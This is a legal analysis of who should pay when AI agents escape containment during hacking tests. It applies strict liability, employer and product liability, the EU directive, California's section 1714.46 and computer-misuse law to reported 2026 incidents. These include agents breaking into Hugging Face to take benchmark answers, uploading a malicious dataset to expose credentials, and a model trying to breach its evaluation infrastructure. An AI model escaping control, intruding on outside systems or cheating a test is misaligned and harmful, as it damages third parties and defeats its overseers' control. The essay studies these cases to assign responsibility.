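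The owner of a wild animal is also strictly liable for the harm it does. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development both to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. The tiger is the closer match in one respect, because it acts on its own. Its owner pays even if the cage was sound and the animal had never hurt anyone. A dog's owner, by contrast, is traditionally strictly liable only if they had reason to know that the particular dog was unusually dangerous. An agent set to hack with its safeguards off is more like the tiger, but even the dog rule might make OpenAI strictly liable, given the warnings its staff had in May and June.

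Some scholars defend strict liability on grounds of fairness, whether or not it improves safety. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that even a reasonable person can wrong someone by handing a task to a thing incapable of care, such as dynamite or AI.

### The Restatement tests

Most courts use the six factors in section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Restatements are summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. The judge, not the jury, decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. One factor alone is not enough, but a claimant does not need all six.

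The table applies them to a hacking test with the model's safeguards removed, and to ordinary use of a released model, such as drafting a letter.

| Factor in section 520 | Hacking test, safeguards removed | Ordinary use of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Arguable: break-ins are likely over many runs, but mostly affect data | No |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Arguable: modest so far, potentially severe | No, for most uses |
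| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed | Partly: some errors remain, but most are minor |
| The activity is not in common usage | Yes | No |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | Yes, if the test network has a route to the internet | No |
| Dangers outweigh the value to the community | Doubtful, because tests improve safety | No |

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) (2010) reduces this to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. "Everyone involved" can include the victim, so OpenAI might argue that the risk would have been much smaller if Hugging Face and its users had protected their credentials.

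Ordinary use fails both tests, which is a problem for Porcaro's proposal because it covers any use of an advanced model. Hacking tests are much more likely to satisfy them, but the result depends on how a judge defines the activity. A single test run looks quite safe, since Anthropic's first search found about one incident for every 47,000 runs. But a judge who considered the whole practice of running such tests would see that it had led to break-ins by four leading developers' models in one year.

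A small chance can also be enough if the possible harm is very great, as with a nuclear accident. Porcaro concedes that the data OpenAI's agents reportedly took, answers to a hacking benchmark, were fairly benign, but thinks more sensitive targets are easy to imagine. Weil's argument to courts goes further and relies on the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction. A judge might find that risk hard to weigh in a claim like Hugging Face's.

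Henson would rewrite the six-factor test for AI. She would drop common usage and location and add a factor for activities whose harms can't be foreseen even with reasonable care. She thinks this factor could be decisive on its own, because developers often don't know what their systems will do. The factor fits escapes badly, because OpenAI had foreseen the general danger and Henson thinks foreseeable harms may belong in negligence. It also conflicts with the Restatement (Third), which requires the risk to be foreseeable.

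### Could careful containment remove the risk?

Courts usually start with the third factor, whether reasonable care can remove the risk. If it can, they see no reason to depart from negligence. Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known explanation of this in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago. The railway spent nearly $1 million cleaning up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. In a line that Henson quotes, Posner wrote that abnormal dangerousness is a property "not of substances, but of activities". He refused to apply strict liability because the chemical had not eaten through the car, and careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak.

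This is a serious obstacle for Hugging Face. Much of what went wrong in 2026 looks preventable, including OpenAI's decision to restart its tests and the configuration error in Meta's tests. The more clearly a victim shows such carelessness, the weaker its argument that care would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

Supporters can reply that the Restatement (Second) requires only a risk that remains after all reasonable precautions, even if some conceivable precaution could remove it. The previously unknown flaw through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July may be such a risk. The behaviour is also not limited to OpenAI's tests. Porcaro cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported that a model had tried to breach its evaluation infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. However, the institute reported only an attempt, and containment is meant to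 stop attempts.

A judge would probably ask whether developers could run the same tests on a network with no internet connection. If they could at a reasonable cost, a negligence rule would seem to be enough. If useful tests need a live connection, the case for strict liability is much stronger.

Developers may be reluctant to make Posner's argument, because any expert they call to show that good containment works will also help the victim show that their own containment was bad. They can argue in the alternative that the risk was avoidable and that they took reasonable care, but the two positions are in tension.

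### Common use, and developers that have let go of a model

Under the Restatement (Third), strict liability does not apply to an activity in common usage, however dangerous it is. Ramakrishnan expects more developers to become able to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make it harder to call developing them abnormal.

Henson answers that people cannot have accepted risks they do not know about. She cites a Pew survey in which only 30 per cent of Americans could identify all six examples of everyday AI use. Her argument is somewhat persuasive for software running unseen inside a hospital, but much less so for a chatbot that people choose to open.

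*Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) supports a stronger argument that hacking tests are uncommon. California's Supreme Court held a pest exterminator strictly liable after cyanide gas escaped from a basement and poisoned a man working nearby. Exterminators commonly used the gas, but they were a small and specialised group. Frontier developers are also a small group, even if all of them run hacking tests. The spread of capable models does not by itself make the tests common, just as blasting stays uncommon although many shops could sell explosives. But if thousands of businesses start using unrestricted agents to look for weaknesses in their own networks, the activity may become common.

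Ramakrishnan's other doctrinal objection is that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. He cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself and not from improper use. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about manufacturers that no longer control an object. That reasoning would protect a developer whose downloadable model someone else misuses, but not a developer that loses control of its own agent during a test. A released model that still runs on the developer's servers is harder to classify, because the developer has sold access without giving up control.

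### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan defends negligence by pointing to the benefits of AI, and the same point is also the broadest objection to strict liability. In another of his examples, a model teaches coding so well that a novice uses the lessons to hack into a crypto wallet. He thinks almost no court would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well.

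Weil's answer, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is to deal with the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular answer. If a user asks for code that could be misused but probably won't be, even a heavily subsidised developer would rather have its model refuse than risk paying for the damage. Only a subsidy for giving that kind of answer would fix this, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon.

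A tougher reply is that an activity should stop if it doesn't earn enough to cover the damage it causes. An English judge took this view in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about a steam traction engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan thinks this view assumes that markets work better than they do. He points to vaccines, where liability costs have probably driven some highly beneficial products off the market or reduced their production.

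His objection is convincing against strict liability for everything a released model does, but weaker against a rule limited to escapes. OpenAI would not need to make ChatGPT more cautious with its users because it had to pay for break-ins during internal tests. It might, however, run fewer tests and release models that it understood less well. Under the Restatement (Second), an activity can be worth carrying on despite its unavoidable risk, but the person who benefits from it must pay for the harm it causes, so that an innocent victim does not bear the loss.

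A limited rule must define what it covers. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can separate abnormally dangerous capabilities from others. A model that can attack a power company on its own is plainly dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, is too. Defining an activity, such as giving an agent hacking tasks with its safeguards removed, would be easier. But that definition would miss some cases, such as the agent that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which was not taking a hacking test.

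### The lack of physical harm

Courts have built the doctrine around injured people and damaged property, and this is the objection that matters most to the victims of 2026. Porcaro admits that a claim over stolen data would therefore not be a "slam-dunk". He expects courts to be more willing to extend the doctrine where a cyberattack threatens physical harm, as an attack on a hospital might. Henson does not ask courts to extend it to purely financial losses.

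None of the known victims has reported an injury or a physically damaged machine. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers, which gives it a better argument than an organisation whose files an agent only read. The railway in *Indiana Harbor Belt* also sought clean-up costs, but a chemical had contaminated its yard. A judge could agree that hacking tests are abnormally dangerous and still reject most of Hugging Face's claim under the rules on financial loss.

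### What a legislature could do

Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts are generally quite hesitant to add activities to that category. Legislatures, however, can impose strict liability on an activity even if it is common, name the companies that must pay, and include losses that the common law leaves out. Congress did something similar for nuclear power. As Henson explains, when an accident qualifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", plant operators waive their defences, and victims need to prove only causation and damage.

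Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make developers liable for some of what their models do. The victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done the same, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, so the bill would let a court presume that the system had whatever state of mind the court would infer from similar human conduct. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

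The bill works well for cases where a customer tells an agent to make money and the agent commits fraud. It works less well for escapes, because a developer testing its own model is also the user. On a literal reading, a victim's claim under the bill would fail if the developer, as the user, could have foreseen the break-in, though the victim would then have a good argument in negligence.

Other proposals are narrower or aim at misuse. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an essay critical of strict liability, mentions one proposal covering AI used in attacks on critical infrastructure and another covering malicious use of models taken from their developers. In Congress, several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more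 reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Weil also called for changes to the law in October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

California could address escapes with a short statute requiring anyone who runs hacking tests with a model's safeguards removed to pay the investigation and repair costs of every outside organisation whose systems the agents enter. The next company in Hugging Face's position could then recover those costs without proving that the developer was careless or persuading a judge that an intrusion into its data counts as physical harm.

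## Treating the agent as an employee or as a defective product

Companies must already pay for much of the harm that their staff and goods cause, sometimes even when they were not careless. An employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if it chose and supervised that employee well. A manufacturer pays when a bottle explodes because of a crack in the glass, however good its factory is. Some scholars would extend one of these rules to AI agents, which might help people harmed by an agent that escaped even though its developer had contained it carefully.

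### The employer's rule

Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the most common form of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of the job. If a delivery driver runs someone over on her round, the injured person can sue the delivery company without proving that the company itself was at fault. Ramakrishnan cites Anat Lior as one of several scholars who would apply this rule to AI. Developers and users would be liable when an agent did something that would be a tort if the agent were a legal person.

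Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish vicarious liability from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, where the employer is liable for its own carelessness. A claim that OpenAI supervised its agents badly would be an ordinary negligence claim about what its staff knew and did, so vicarious liability matters most when the developer did nothing wrong.

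The Restatement (Third) of Agency excludes from the rule an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that goes online to buy party supplies, gets into an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks making the user or developer pay for the fraud would badly strain the rule.

The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the work the agents were assigned. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and they reportedly took answers to a hacking benchmark. An employer isn't necessarily protected by having prohibited the conduct, so OpenAI might still be liable even if it argued that its agents were not supposed to be on the internet at all. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his company had forbidden this in writing.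 The company still had to pay because he was doing his job, even though he did it badly. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server to cheat on a test looks similar.

It may be less clear who the employer is. Hiring an independent contractor does not usually create vicarious liability, and Gabison and Xian explain that courts look at the contract and at who had control. In Irregular's tests, the developer supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment, so each might say the agent was working for the other. Ramakrishnan adds that some companies whose carelessness contributes to the harm, such as an outside testing firm or a data supplier, could not plausibly count as the agent's employer. He would apply negligence law to them instead, perhaps holding them liable only if they had been grossly negligent or reckless.

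### Can software commit a tort?

An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee has committed a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, Cullen O'Keefe compares telling AI systems to follow current law to telling cows or rocks to follow it. If an agent owed Hugging Face no duty, it committed no tort against Hugging Face, and OpenAI is not vicariously liable.

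O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the Fordham Law Review, propose to make AI agents "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. They point out that rights and duties already don't always go together, because the law protects young children and comatose patients while requiring much less of them than of other people. An AI agent would be the reverse case, with duties but no rights. The main historical example of people in that position is slavery, which the article discusses and firmly rejects as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal critically but agrees that the category would not be new, because the law already has actors without full personhood.

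O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors mainly want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, rather than to secure compensation for victims. They do not claim that their proposal should change the existing liability rules. But O'Keefe notes that giving agents real legal duties would also make it possible for them to commit the tort that an employer's liability depends on.

A simpler solution is for a court to decide whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The Rhode Island bill takes this approach, which needs no new kind of legal actor. O'Keefe's main objection is that the comparison will become harder as agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies. The Hugging Face breach already shows some of this difficulty. Hundreds of agents cooperated, and a court might have to decide whether to compare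 them to one intruder or to a group, some of whose members did nothing wrong individually. Still, the comparison is probably good enough for most break-ins, because a person who took over someone else's server without permission would plainly have done wrong.

The agent's state of mind is a further problem, because breaking into a computer is usually an intentional wrong. Ayres and Balkin think software has no intentions of the relevant kind. Ramakrishnan argues instead that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has intent in the sense tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. O'Keefe et al. take a similar view, and add that even if AI systems have no mental states, courts could look for a functional equivalent.

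Agency law also requires the agent's consent, which Gabison and Xian think current AI systems cannot really give. This seems a smaller obstacle, since the rule on employer liability protects strangers, and whether the agent consented makes no difference to them.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan worries more about calling an AI system negligent than about calling it a thief. A model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could describe as careless. Some scholars would instead compare its error rate with that of human professionals. But if nearly all doctors come to use the same model, its error rate will match theirs, and it will never be negligent under this test. A general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down has no human counterpart to compare it with. This objection is less important for escapes, because a court can decide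 that an agent had no permission to enter a server without knowing an average error rate.

He also thinks vicarious liability focuses on the wrong party. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A court might call the model negligent if it made the answer up. But if it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably even though the developer was careless. Google's test may be a similar case. An agent that mistook a real company for the fictional one of the same name may have done what a careful human tester would have done with the same instructions. Any carelessness lay in choosing the name without checking whether a real company used it.

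The rule could also distort what developers spend on safety. A developer worried about misuse can train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check users' identities and give approved users an unrestricted model. If it pays damages only when the model itself behaves badly, it has some reason to prefer the training even where identity checks would prevent as much harm or more. This matters less for hacking tests, because a break-in would cost the developer the same whether better training or a better barrier could have prevented it.

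Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one real advantage. If a developer had to answer for its escaped agent's fraud as an employer would, the victim could recover purely financial losses. Current negligence law does not allow this, because the developer has no duty to protect strangers from such losses. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts saying intelligent-sounding things about the markets, and someone who loses money by trading on its remarks cannot sue the trader.

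Ramakrishnan prefers to fill this gap with his proposed new duty for developers. Vicarious liability fills less of it for break-ins anyway, because an employer owes only what the employee would owe. Under *Intel v. Hamidi*, a human intruder who read files on a California server without damaging or slowing it would probably not be liable for trespass. If so, OpenAI would owe nothing for an agent that did the same.

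### Sharkey's case for products liability

Under products liability, the claimant only has to show that the agent was defective, so the court doesn't have to decide whether an agent can do wrong. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the New York University law professor Catherine Sharkey, argues that this body of law has repeatedly adapted to new technology. In the 19th century, a person injured by a product could usually sue only the seller they had bought it from. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) allowed a driver to sue a car manufacturer he had no contract with. As mass production spread, courts made manufacturers strictly liable for items that came off the production line with a fault. Sharkey sees AI as the next step, since a flaw in one model can cause harm wherever people use it.

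Courts have often limited the word "product" to physical things. Sharkey would have them consider instead whether something is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. ChatGPT would then be a product, while a model tuned on one law firm's files might be more like a service. The law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product, but courts in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

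She also values the information that lawsuits produce. Regulators approve a drug on limited evidence, and later suits uncover dangers and give its maker a reason to keep testing. She would like AI to have both a safety review before release and products liability afterwards, and thinks liability could substitute for the review while none exists.

Victims of a dangerous agent would usually allege a design defect, meaning that the product is dangerous even when made as planned. California has two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Placing this burden on the manufacturer helps a claimant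 who knows little about how a model works. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

The victim need not have bought the product. California's Supreme Court extended strict products liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car apparently lost its drive shaft and hit another vehicle. The court reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers, because buyers can choose and inspect what they buy.

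Ramakrishnan thinks the law still pays too much attention to buyers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone made its product into a bomb. The claimants could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Likewise, an aggressive hacking agent that attacks a stranger might be behaving as the company that bought it expected.

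### Escapes from testing come before any sale

OpenAI had neither sold nor released its research model, so products liability would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach. Sharkey's essay assumes a product that is already on the market. She argues that liability will make companies test their products properly before launch, but the escapes of 2026 happened during tests. Her wider principle, that the party best placed to prevent the harm should pay, does support holding OpenAI liable. That principle is a good reason to change the rule, but a court applying the present rule would still look for a sale or distribution.

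Courts have relaxed that requirement before. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's Supreme Court applied strict products liability to companies that lease or lend goods. Those companies still passed the goods to someone else for commercial reasons, whereas a developer running its own agent passes it to nobody. Ramakrishnan warns that dropping the requirement would have side effects, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects. A hobbyist who builds a free model into an app might have to pay for a flaw that only the model's developer could have prevented.

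Some of the 2026 cases may be less clear-cut. Anthropic had already released Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, so the police could argue that the product was on the market. Anthropic would answer that it was running the model for itself and had not supplied that copy to anyone.

A victim might also have a product liability claim against the outside company that made the software tool through which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, if that tool was defective. Irregular supplied test environments to several developers, but it would probably argue that it built them to order, which would make them a service under Sharkey's distinction between mass-market and custom software.

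Even if there were a sale, a design-defect claim would miss much of what went wrong. Neither OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July nor its on-call staff's advice that there was no need to stop was part of any model's design. Ramakrishnan expects jurors asked to consider alternative designs to pay too little attention to such decisions. A claimant can usually bring a negligence claim as well, but Ramakrishnan fears the jury would carry the same narrow focus over to it.

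### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, settles that software can be a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so victims of this year's escapes cannot rely on it.

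The preamble to the European Union's product liability directive states that AI systems are products, whether customers download them or use them over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. This test suits bystanders better than one based on what consumers expect. The preamble adds that manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm this causes. But a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

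The directive is much more restrictive about who can claim. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though an insurer that has paid one of them can claim in their place. People can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. A purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy does not by itself give them a claim.

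Almost none of the known victims would qualify, even if the directive had applied in July. Hugging Face would not, because it is a company. The 53 ChatGPT users whose images leaked are individuals, but the preamble distinguishes a leak from the destruction of data, so they would have to rely on privacy law unless the leak had made them ill. The German wiki might come closest. If a private person ran it as a hobby and the agents corrupted its pages, that person could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a backup made restoration free.

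The directive can cover an unreleased model, which is an important difference from American law. A product not yet on the market is "put into service" when someone first uses it commercially in the Union, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer that used an unreleased model to write code in its Paris office would therefore struggle to argue that the directive did not apply.

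It is less clear that a hacking test counts as putting the model into service. The developer could argue that testing comes before a product's first use, and the preamble's examples of products put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which people start using for their ordinary purpose. If the test ran on American servers and the agent then broke into a German one, a court would also have to decide whether the developer had used the model "in the Union". The developer would have to prove that it never marketed the model or put it into service, because that is a defence.

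European businesses can still bring claims under national law, which usually require fault. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have strengthened claimants' procedural position in non-contractual claims of this kind, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in October. Neither the surviving directive nor the withdrawn one therefore helps a European company in Hugging Face's position.

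### What California's section 1714.46 removes

California has passed a law about the narrower problem of companies blaming their AI systems. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites the case as an example but finds no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the legislature was acting as a precaution.

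Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike products liability, it does not depend on a sale, so it covers a developer testing its own model.

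The section leaves every other defence in place. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. The legislature made this explicit in a late amendment, after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

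OpenAI could therefore tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of agents working together, or that Hugging Face should have found the leaked credentials, but not that the agents made their own decision and OpenAI is not responsible for it. The first and last of these arguments may sound alike in court, since both would begin with evidence that the agents did something unexpected. The judge would have to let OpenAI use that evidence to show what it could have foreseen, but not to shift the blame to the agents. Jurors who divide fault by percentage presumably cannot assign the agents a share.

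The section only takes away a defence, which a defendant needs only once the claimant has made out a case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that claimants must still establish every element of their claims. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. A claimant might still argue that if an agent's autonomy is no defence, whatever the agent does counts as the developer's own act, and California has in effect adopted the employer's rule. One of the pending California suits relies on the section, so a court may soon have to interpret it.

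Suppose an agent escapes from a test and its victim sues for negligence, but the developer persuades the jury that it took every reasonable precaution. The claim fails, and section 1714.46 doesn't help the victim, because the developer's defense didn't depend on blaming the agent.

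## Suing under computer misuse laws

Anyone who breaks into another person's computer commits a crime, and in the United States the victim can often sue them for it. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July to copy test answers, it would not matter how careful the engineer had been. LASST thinks the law should treat OpenAI the same way when its agents break in. Its complaint states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

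If LASST is right, a victim only has to prove unlawful access, not poor containment, an abnormally dangerous activity or a defective product. But computer misuse statutes are mainly criminal laws, and their offences depend on what the defendant knew or intended. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose agents have also broken into other companies, warns that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

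### LASST's suit against OpenAI

LASST, with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The defendants are the company OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. The case appears to be the first public one that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

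LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502). Bot Mutiny lists three alleged violations: accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing them to be accessed, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses, worms and similar code. The last allegation probably refers to a malicious dataset that the agents uploaded, which made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials.

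LASST cannot sue directly under section 502. The standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), requires the claimant to own or lease the computer or data, and LASST owned none of it. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant rely on a breach of almost any other law, including a criminal law it could not sue under directly. In 1998 California's Supreme Court allowed the company Stop Youth Addiction to sue a supermarket chain this way for selling cigarettes to children.

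Since voters narrowed the law in 2004, a private claimant must have suffered an injury of its own and lost money or property. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach, and that it has given three briefings. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted staff time as a sufficient loss when an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could argue that LASST diverted nothing because explaining AI incidents to regulators is part of its normal work.

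LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices are unfair independently of section 502, because OpenAI makes other people bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. Lotz reports that the complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. This part of the claim might survive even if LASST fails to prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

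LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, directly or through its agents. It also wants its attorneys' fees, but it does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. Hugging Face is not a party and would receive nothing if LASST won. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons".

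Whitmer hopes that an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The requested wording may be too weak for that, because it forbids only *knowing* access, and OpenAI would not obviously violate it if an agent escaped without anyone at the company noticing. A court would also need to think that OpenAI was likely to break the law again. LASST argues that it is, citing OpenAI agents' earlier attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and the intrusions into Australian government websites.

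OpenAI denies that the suit has any merit and says it has taken several actions since the breach. As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled on any part of the case by early December.

### The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Hugging Face has a more direct claim than LASST because it owns the computers. Under section 1030(g) of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation can sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

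The violation must also involve one of five listed consequences. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain US government computers. Damage to ten or more computers can increase the criminal penalty, but it is not one of the five. So the owners of the 15 machines that ran an Anthropic agent's code would probably have to show $5,000 in losses, though they could try to add their losses together.

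Hugging Face would easily pass that threshold if its forensic work and rebuilding count. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the trial judge counted the hours that Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's agent.

The harder requirement is the mental state. The offences most relevant to an escape are these:

- **Obtaining information, (a)(2).** The defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed its authorisation, and obtain information.
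- **Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A).** It must knowingly transmit a program or command and intentionally cause damage.
- **Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B).** It must intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage.
- **Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C).** It must intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but it need not have been at fault over the damage that followed.

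*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a claim under the reckless damage offence is plausible, because a developer consciously disregards a known risk when it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software, and leaves it a link to the outside world. The paper relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a graduate student's self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a car manufacturer had intentionally accessed a vehicle's system with a remote update and caused unintended damage.

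Neither case solves the main problem of proving intentional access, because in both a human intended the access and only the damage was unintended. Morris misjudged how fast his program would copy itself, but he meant it to enter other people's machines. Porsche meant to send its update to the car. The recklessness in (a)(5)(B) also applies only to the damage, so a claimant who proved that OpenAI had recklessly allowed an escape would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers.

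Section 1030(g) also excludes any claim for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added this exclusion in 2001, after Toshiba agreed to a settlement of about $2 billion in a suit over faulty code in its laptops' floppy-disk controllers. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers a complaint about a badly built test environment, because such a complaint concerns software design. Hugging Face would do better to base its claim on the decision to restart the tests, which involved no design. The exclusion applies only to the federal act, so it would not prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

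### Who accessed the computer?

A court must decide whether OpenAI accessed anything before it considers what OpenAI intended. The closest authority is Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith read this to mean a person. Perplexity's shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it could not access anything under the statute, and the user had accessed Amazon with its help.

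It mattered that only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) contrasts this with *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the defendant was liable and its own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform.

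The Hugging Face breach looks more like *Power Ventures*. OpenAI chose the task and ran the agents, which did not go through a customer's computer to reach Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the only party that could have been using it, so the ruling that protected Perplexity may help Hugging Face.

OpenAI's best answer is that it was no longer using the tool. Smith left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry to a server, but OpenAI can say it had lost control. Although the case was civil, he also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A judge unsure whether a company "accesses" a computer through an escaped agent would therefore have a reason to rule for OpenAI.

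*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, suggests looking for a connection between someone's purposeful conduct and the particular thing the machine did. The relevant factors are how precisely the person defined the objective, whether they built the system to produce the unlawful result, and how far that result was from ordinary, foreseeable use. By these factors, the escapes fall somewhere in the middle, because OpenAI told its agents to hack and removed the safeguards that would have discouraged them, but built the test to keep the hacking inside it.

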